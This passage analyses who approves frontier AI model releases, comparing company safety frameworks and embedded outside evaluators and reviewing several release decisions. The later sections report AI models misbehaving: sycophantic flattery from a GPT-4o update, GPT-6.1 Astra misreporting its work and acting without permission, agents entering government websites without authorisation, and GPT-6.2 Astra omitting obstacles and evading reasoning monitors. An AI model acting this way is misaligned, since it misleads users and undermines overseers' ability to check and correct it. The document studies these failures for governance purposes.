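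An agent can do part of what accountability requires. It can keep a complete record of what it looked at and answer questions about it at any hour, without getting defensive about its reputation. But its explanation, like a person's, may not describe what really produced the decision. Penalising it is harder, because it has no salary, licence or freedom to lose. Its owner can retrain it or switch it off, which may prevent the next mistake, but the company pays for that, not the agent. The four laws in the table above all assume a human being. A regulator can't effectively ban a model from the profession if the company can run another copy under a different name.

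Thompson's limit on the excuse of ignorance means that a human can fairly answer for an agent even if nobody can predict what it will do. The person who deploys an agent may not foresee the particular thing it does wrong, but can be expected to know the kinds of things agents do wrong. California makes roughly this argument when it calls the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable.

Naming a human is not enough, though, if the agent makes the decisions in practice. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Suppose an agent at the battery company makes 500 small design decisions a day and an engineer must sign for each. Checking each decision for five minutes would take nearly 42 hours a day, so the engineer will sign without reading and be blamed if something catches fire.

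The company could instead make the engineer answerable for the limits on what the agent may change, and let the agent act freely within them. The agent could reasonably be allowed to stop a shipment too, since a false alarm does little harm and a person can review it. The decision to send the lorries out should stay with someone who has time to read the heat tests and something to lose by ignoring them.

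## Who approves a release at frontier AI developers

Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, face a decision like the battery company's several times a year. They write their own rules for making it, in documents usually called safety frameworks. These cover which dangers the company tests for, what safeguards a dangerous model needs and who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Some frameworks assign that decision to a named office, but others barely specify who makes it.

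### OpenAI's chief executive and advisers

At OpenAI, one person, the chief executive or a delegate, decides whether to approve a release. That person hears from the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the process.

OpenAI staff first run a standard set of tests on the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold in any of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates an unprecedented kind of threat. If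 the tests leave too much doubt, the group can ask for a deeper study.

A model that reaches the High threshold also needs a Safeguards Report. For each way the harm could happen, the report lists the safeguards, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. It is supposed to keep its proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

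The group's chair makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and the members, so in effect one person decides on the advice of another, whom the first can replace. The group must send its reasons with its recommendation, but the framework doesn't require it to include dissenting opinions. If three members favoured a release and two thought it dangerous, the chief executive might never hear about the two. Attaching every dissent would take little effort and would prevent a repeat of what happened to the managers who approved Challenger's launch. OpenAI's employees can at least ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so someone who ran a worrying test could check whether the summary included it.

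The group does have the final say on whether the framework covers a doubtful case, and a model outside the framework doesn't need a Capabilities Report. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and major changes to existing models, such as publishing their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

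OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group's advice, and the group cannot "filibuster". This is sensible when the chief executive needs to withdraw a dangerous model at once, but the same clause lets leadership release a model without that advice. OpenAI could keep most of the benefit by letting leadership act without the group only to restrict or withdraw a model.

### What OpenAI's board can do

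The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review a decision and demand reports about it, and the board can reverse it. The committee also gained authority to require safeguards or halt a release in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed the terms of its corporate restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The veto over releases therefore belongs to directors rather than to the specialists who examined the model.

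A board can use such a power only if it hears about the problem in time. Reversing a release is also less effective than refusing it, because people may already have misused the model, and the company can't recall weights that others have downloaded.

The directors may also have divided loyalties. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site that is very critical of the company, points out that nine of the 11 directors of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business, also sit on the business's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026. The other nine have to consider investors as well as the Foundation's mission. They are not the disinterested panel that William Saunders, the former OpenAI safety researcher, had in mind, though this doesn't show that they would approve a dangerous model.

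OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds another board for Europe, the directors of OpenAI Ireland, who oversee the largest risks there. However, it refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how the company governs deployment.

### A framework overtaken by its models

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework, and the company does not appear to have published a replacement since.

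The delay matters because the April 2025 version did not specify adequate safeguards for a Critical model. It required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before the update.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. If the report is right, the advisory group may have less evidence to base its advice on, although the formal decision rule hasn't changed.

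OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts gives some staff the right to stop work during training and testing, but it does not apply to releases. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity themselves, although the news site eWeek made the stop sound automatic. Because the pause depends on these teams, it is unclear what happens if nobody answers.

### Two signatures at Anthropic

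At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both sign off. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after both have approved the risk report. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors.

Either signatory can withhold approval, so this is formally a stronger check than OpenAI's advisory group. Its strength in practice depends on how willing the second signatory is to refuse. Jared Kaplan, who took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, is one of Anthropic's founders. He knows the technology extremely well and has a great deal to lose if a model causes a disaster, but he also has a stake in the company's success. An officer who held no shares and whom the chief executive could not remove would be closer to Amazon's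 Bar Raiser, an interviewer from outside the hiring team who can veto a hire.

The two executives sign a report on the company's models as a group, rather than a separate form for each release. The August 2026 report, for example, assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. Assessing models together should help the executives notice dangers that build up across several of them, including models that only Anthropic's staff use. But a model finished in September would need a separate check that the August reasoning still applied to it.

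The policy also requires the board and the Trust to approve a release when the case for it relies heavily on risks posed by competitors. This seems the right place for a second check, because any developer can argue that a rival's model is just as dangerous and that releasing its own adds little harm. The argument is sometimes true, but developers can then use each release to justify the next.

OpenAI's framework allows a similar argument without requiring anyone else's approval. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are strict, but the chief executive decides whether OpenAI has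 met them.

### The other developers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) requires a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, before any model that has crossed a danger threshold is generally released. An appropriate corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate. The framework lists several councils as examples but does not say which one decides on a given release. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (both February 2025) leave the decision to senior executives. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) provides for "risk owners" to deal with particular dangers but does not say who approves a release.

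Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Developer | Who decides | Who advises | Who can block | Who is told afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety Advisory Group | The board and its safety committee | The board's safety committee |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, jointly | Staff who prepare the risk report | Either signatory; in some cases the board or the Trust | The board and the Trust |
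| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | An "appropriate" governance body | Teams that test the model and write the safety case | That body | Governments, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public |
| Meta (February 2025) | A leadership team | Research and product teams, and other reviewers | The leadership team | Not specified |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Staff who test the model and recommend what to do | The same executives | Not specified |
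| xAI (August 2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Authorities, if there is an imminent threat |

None of these companies has adopted consensus among everyone who reviewed the model. Outsiders can't tell whether a Google DeepMind council decides by consensus, by majority vote or by deferring to its chair. The company's default is that a model that has crossed a threshold should stay unreleased if the council can't agree that the safety case is adequate.

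OpenAI and Microsoft both let the person who approves a release delegate the decision. The delegate might be a better judge, but might also run the product awaiting approval. A company can address this conflict of interest by publishing the delegate's job title with each decision and barring anyone whose pay depends on the launch from being the delegate.

### How assessors score the rules

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria are based on risk management in established hazardous industries and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have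 scored 52 per cent, so each company could raise its score substantially by adopting practices its competitors already follow.

Nearly all the companies had failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept. Without one, two signatories can approve the same release even if one thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand and the other thinks it is one in a million. Most of the frameworks also lacked a capability threshold at which development would pause and a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

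These scores measure written frameworks, which companies may ignore, and a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice. Standards from aviation or nuclear power may also require estimates that nobody can yet make reliably for AI. Still, outsiders can only hold a company to rules it has written down, and a decision-maker under commercial pressure will find a vague rule easier to satisfy than a precise one.

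The Future of Life Institute publishes a broader index in which independent reviewers give companies letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. These grades are a poor guide to decision rules because they also cover matters such as current harms and information sharing. The recommendations are more useful here, since the July 2026 edition recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the safety advisers and that Google DeepMind say who can halt a deployment.

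Google DeepMind could meet the request made of it by adding a sentence to its framework. OpenAI would have to change who makes the decision, and there are serious arguments for and against that change.

### Should the advisers have a veto?

The advisers at OpenAI are there to examine severe harm, not to judge how much a new model would help medical researchers or whether delaying it would leave people using a less safe one. Somebody has to consider all of this together, and an adviser with a veto could block a release after considering only part of it. A reviewer who will get the blame for a disaster, but not for a delay, also has a reason to refuse too often.

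A chief executive who alone accepts the remaining risk can't say afterwards that the safety team approved it. If the safety team has a veto, it shares the responsibility, and the chief executive may examine the evidence less closely. In Piezunka and Schilke's experiments, people approved more readily when a second approval was needed.

The argument for a veto starts from the fact that better advice can correct a decision-maker's mistaken beliefs, but not a willingness to accept too much danger. Suppose a wrongful release would do 99 times as much damage as a wrongful block, which makes 1 per cent the highest acceptable chance of danger. The advisers correctly estimate a 3 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. The chief executive believes them but releases it anyway, because the company would bear only some of the harm and he or she would accept any risk up to 5 per cent.

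Advisers can also use the wrong limit. If they refuse anything above 0.2 per cent, they will block a model with a 0.5 per cent chance of danger that the company ought to release. If the damage from a wrongful block counts as 1, releasing the 3 per cent model has an expected loss of 2.97, against 0.97 for holding it, so the chief executive's mistake adds 2 to the expected loss. Blocking the 0.5 per cent model has an expected loss of 0.995, against 0.495 for releasing it, so the advisers' mistake adds 0.5. With these figures, four mistakes like the advisers' do as much expected damage as one like the chief executive's. A veto is therefore worth having even if the advisers are clearly too cautious, although not if they block nearly everything.

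A veto is much weaker when the person it restrains appoints the people who hold it. Members of OpenAI's group serve for one year and need the leadership's approval to stay. If they had a veto, they would be in a similar position to Thiokol's managers, who gave up their veto over Challenger's launch under pressure from a customer. The group's chair would hold the veto alone, since the chair makes its decisions.

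Longer terms should therefore come before the veto, as should a rule that only the board's safety committee can remove a member. The veto could cover only whether the safeguards for a High or Critical model are adequate. If the chief executive disagreed with a veto, the safety committee would decide, and the model would stay unreleased until it did. The chief executive would still decide everything else, including whether a safe model is worth releasing.

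As a smaller change than giving someone a veto, OpenAI could require its leadership to tell the board's committee before going ahead with a release against the advisers' recommendation, and to tell the public soon afterwards. This would make it harder to overrule the advisers casually. OpenAI already promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but it makes no specific promise to disclose when its leadership has overruled the advisers.

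### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, would get "employee-like access". Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can see the unpublished evidence and tell the public what conclusions it supports.

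EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks. The Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) adds that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

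In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, described assessments with four organisations on more limited terms. The table compares those terms with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Main limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Redactions in a few set categories |
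| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and records of suspicious behaviour | Redactions; restrictions on using what staff say |
| METR, at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redactions |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning and selected internal tests | Redactions; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
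| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

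This rule prevents evaluators from publishing gossip, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that insiders are best placed to provide. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That requirement might well deter someone in the position of the battery company's fifth reviewer. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

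Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves which of its staff can take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how far the refusals weakened its conclusions. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

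Some evaluators are more independent than others. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, but also notes a report that Goodfire rejected OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially or operationally.

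METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the one it described in October for the embedded team. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

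The evaluators can still disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two executives had to approve the risk report's conclusions. Public disagreement from an outsider with access to much of the same evidence should make those executives more careful about the next report.

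None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to block a release. Under its arrangement with Anthropic, METR can only publish its findings. Anthropic compares this arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners report to an authority that can order the bank to stop. OpenAI's evaluators may have a better route to stopping a release, because Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt one. Transluce can also take a dispute about access or redactions to the committee directly.

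But the committee may not get the findings in time. Transluce's pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks, so a model that OpenAI releases before Christmas will be in use before the pilot ends. An evaluator who can't block a release could still affect it if the company had to wait for the report, or at least for a short warning to the board.

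## AI release decisions and what they show

A company can write good approval rules and then ignore them, so its actual decisions matter too. For each decision, it helps to ask who raised a concern, who decided, what that person knew, what would have happened by default and what happened afterwards, though outsiders can rarely answer all five questions.

The public record also overrepresents bad releases, because users complain when a release goes wrong but few people hear about a model that a company held back. For example, Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, which most outsiders learned only later. Suppose a company makes 50 sound decisions to hold a model and five bad decisions to release one. If reporters find out about all five bad releases but only five of the holds, the company will seem to be wrong half the time, although it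 was right in 50 of 55 cases.

Results are also a poor test of a decision, because a careless approval usually does no visible harm and a careful one can turn out badly. The best evidence is what people knew and did before they saw the result, especially if they wrote it down at the time. Someone's memory of a meeting, recounted years later in a lawsuit, is less reliable.

### A test in India

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and improving it before the public release. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before deployment. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times he had heard that Microsoft tested the model on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's approval.

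Microsoft at first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company said that a small test had included results from an early version of the model. The safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft confirmed its main point. It is still unclear who at Microsoft authorised the test and whether that person knew about the review.

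The board's approval was formally required, but nothing physically prevented Microsoft from starting without it. A European drug batch, by contrast, stays in quarantine until a Qualified Person certifies it. An AI developer could similarly keep a new model off public servers until the reviewers record their approval.

According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's directors heard about the test in India from an employee who approached one of them after a board meeting. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it during the meeting.

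### Dismissing the sole decider

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had written a long memo against him. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said most of the evidence in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

One item in the documents concerned the release of a model called GPT-4 Turbo. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had allegedly told Murati that the legal department thought the model did not need the joint safety board's review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer said he had not given that advice. Another of the four directors, Helen Toner, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

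These are allegations from people who wanted Altman gone. The board that replaced them hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It found that they dismissed him because trust had broken down, not because they were concerned about product safety. Toner's account partly fits this, because directors who can't trust what they hear about safety have lost trust in the chief executive, even if no particular product worries them.

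The dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The letter is weak evidence about who was right. Employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that deal at risk. The directors had also told staff almost nothing about their reasons, so many may have signed because the dismissal seemed arbitrary.

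The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, who was the sole decision-maker, but in practice they could not run the company without him. Refusing a single release, for example by holding one model for another month, would have been a smaller step and probably easier to sustain, because the board would not have had to persuade 700 people to work for somebody else.

### The GPT-4o update

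In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its new model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a May launch date. An anonymous source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. If the source was right, release had become the default before the safety testing was finished.

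OpenAI has been much more open about a later decision on the same model. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that proved sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to approve the update.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways. Automated tests measured its skill at mathematics and coding, its personality and its general usefulness. Experienced staff talked to it, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Safety tests, which could block a launch, mainly measured whether the model might help a malicious user. Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, in which a company gives people different versions and compares their reactions.

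The automated tests of OpenAI's new version mostly looked good, and users liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, but no test before launch measured it. The company gave more weight to the good test results and user feedback than to a few testers' unease, and it released the new version.

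By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The withdrawal was fairly quick, but people had already acted on the model's advice by then.

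OpenAI admitted that launching was "the wrong call". Even without hindsight, it should have given the A/B test less weight. One of the changes in the update had rewarded the model during training for getting a thumbs-up from users, and the test used the same signal as one of its measures. A model that had learned to please people too much would pass because of that fault. The uneasy testers were the check least likely to share this weakness.

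OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. The company's early assessment was that the changes caused the trouble in combination. Boeing's engineers and regulators had a similar problem with MCAS, where each group saw only part of the design.

A vague worry can justify a delay even if it is usually mistaken. Suppose one in 20 updates that score well has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 10 per cent of the sound ones. When they do feel uneasy, the chance of a fault is

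(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24 per cent.

If a bad launch does ten times as much damage as a needless delay, the company should hold any update with more than about a 9 per cent chance of a fault. It should therefore wait when the testers are uneasy, because even if they are wrong about three times in four, the chance of a fault is still about 25 per cent.

OpenAI changed its approval process afterwards. It had previously used its tests for deception and hallucination (stating made-up facts) more to track progress than to block launches. It now promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, based on people's judgment even when an A/B test looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial with volunteer users for some launches.

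The company promised explicit approval of a model's behaviour before every launch, but did not say who would give it or who had approved the April update. It could also have kept the same decision-maker but promised that this person would find out why testers were uneasy before overruling them.

### Many signatures and one override at Meta

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from a Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. One passage permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passage after Reuters asked about it, and a spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with company policy.

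If four reviewers each had an independent 70 per cent chance of objecting to such a passage, all four would let it through less than 1 per cent of the time, so they probably did not make four independent mistakes. Each department may have read a very long document mainly for its own kind of problem, with the lawyers looking for legal exposure and the engineers for rules they could not implement. Each may also have assumed that the ethicist had dealt with the ethics. Or all four may have noticed the passage and thought it acceptable, in which case a fifth reviewer from the same company would have made little difference.

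Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apparently made some decisions about chatbot safety himself, according to internal documents from New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit against the company. Reuters reported on the documents in January 2026. Early in 2024, safety staff objected to chatbots that could have romantic conversations with under-18s. According to a summary of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed, although he also wanted to keep explicit conversations away from younger teenagers. In a message in March, an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the AI team's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision".

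All of this evidence dates from the time of the decisions, but some of it is stronger than the rest. The summary is someone's account of what Zuckerberg thought. The message is an employee's account of what managers said Zuckerberg had decided, and managers sometimes cite the boss's authority to end an argument. Meta accused New Mexico of choosing documents selectively, and fairly pointed out that even these show Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users.

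If the message is accurate, the safety staff raised the problem and somebody with the power to decide heard them and disagreed, so the usual advice to listen to experts would not have changed the result. Only a person who could refuse to launch the product without parental controls would have done so. Meta announced such controls in October 2025, about a year and a half after the message. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version.

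### GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra because the model could carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically for that reason. But OpenAI also said at the time that it would eventually release Astra, so the remaining decisions were about timing and safeguards.

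OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations received it first and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI argued that it had learned from the attack on Hugging Face in July. It had since tested the safeguards that protected its public products at the time, and believed they would have prevented the attack. It had also added stronger ones, including monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity.

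The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was dropping the release because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the findings in an interview for the article. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two respects.

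The model was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would proceed with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Each fault makes the other more dangerous, because a user who gets a false report is less likely to discover that the model exceeded its instructions.

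Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that it had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Both may have had the same source, because training that rewards a model for finishing a task can also discourage it from stopping to ask permission.

Journalists disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont called it a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, reported that the company would not release the model. Both were partly right. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. It gave up one product and some months of sales, but kept most of the value of what it had spent on training.

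OpenAI cancelled the release even though going ahead was the strong default. It had a release date and was putting out models very quickly. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, points out that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models that same month. Altman was also due to address its annual developer conference the next day. After the news, some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

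OpenAI also had reasons to look careful. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were to meet President Trump the day after the Astra announcement. Jackson mostly rejects the suspicion that the whole episode was for publicity, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI can be given credit whatever its motives, because researchers found a problem, the company took it seriously enough to lose money, and the public learned roughly what the problem was.

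Jackson argues mainly that OpenAI should not have been the one to decide. Any developer makes more money if it has the best model on the market, and OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its agents or to disclose incidents promptly. Its restraint also did not bind competitors, who could take advantage of the delay. These are good reasons to want an outside check. But OpenAI's own researchers ran the tests that exposed the faults, and a regulator would have depended on them or needed equally good access. A government's power to refuse a release would work best if the company were already looking for reasons to hold back.

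### The next Astra

OpenAI kept releasing models after announcing on 28 September that GPT-6.1 Astra was not safe enough. GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September, according to TMTPost's *GPT-6.1 Terra发布，评论区：拉完了*, a Chinese report. In late October, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presented a faster, cheaper model for everyday computer work. On 17 November, 50 days after the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as its new frontier model for the hardest projects.

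Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the safety document OpenAI published with the release. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure how far a model behaves as people want. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It also showed more signs of noticing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

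Leaving out known obstacles sounds like a milder form of the dishonesty that Jain described in September. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been much more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra, the version OpenAI withheld, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't establish that. Outsiders also can't tell whether the new model met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or whether the standard had changed, because they don't know what it was.

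Judging each model against the one before it also lets small increases in misbehaviour add up. If a company accepts a 5 per cent increase ten times in a row, the last model will misbehave 63 per cent more often than the original. NASA's managers got used to damaged O-rings in much the same way. GPT-6 Astra was also a doubtful standard for comparison. Jackson cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which it made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Mowshowitz expects the challenge to grow and such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks equal scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. A fixed limit would avoid the drift, provided that the company also kept its tests hard for models to recognise.

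### Who made the decision

Most of these decisions have no publicly named decider.

| Decision | Who raised a concern | Who decided, as far as is public | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | A former OpenAI researcher, afterwards | Someone at Microsoft | Microsoft's second statement |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some expert testers | OpenAI, with no individual named | The company's own account |
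| Meta's chatbot rules | Reuters, afterwards | Three departments and the chief ethicist | A document that Meta confirmed |
| Meta's parental controls, 2024 | Staff who wanted them | Zuckerberg, reportedly | An employee's second-hand message |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI, with no individual named | Jain's statements |

Zuckerberg is the only person named in the third column, and the evidence for that entry is the weakest in the table. OpenAI's written rules give the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate, but the company attributed both of its decisions to "we". A company can apologise in those terms, but they don't identify the person who weighed the evidence, so nobody can question that person.

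It matters a good deal who made the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. If Jain could refuse the release alone, OpenAI has a safety veto in practice that isn't in its written rules. If Altman decided on Jain's advice, the same findings might not stop the next model, because he or a successor could weigh them differently. Whether the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation is also unclear, since Jain's stated reasons were dishonesty and overreach, which are not among the three dangers the group formally assesses. OpenAI could answer both questions in a sentence without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

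### Staff who object

GPT-6 Astra's release also drew criticism from researchers. Forkast, a news site, describes "significant internal dissent" in September 2026 and reports that Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams publicly expressed deep concern about how hard the model's reasoning was becoming to monitor. OpenAI's partial answer was that monitors that looked only at the model's actions worked better on GPT-6 Astra than on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

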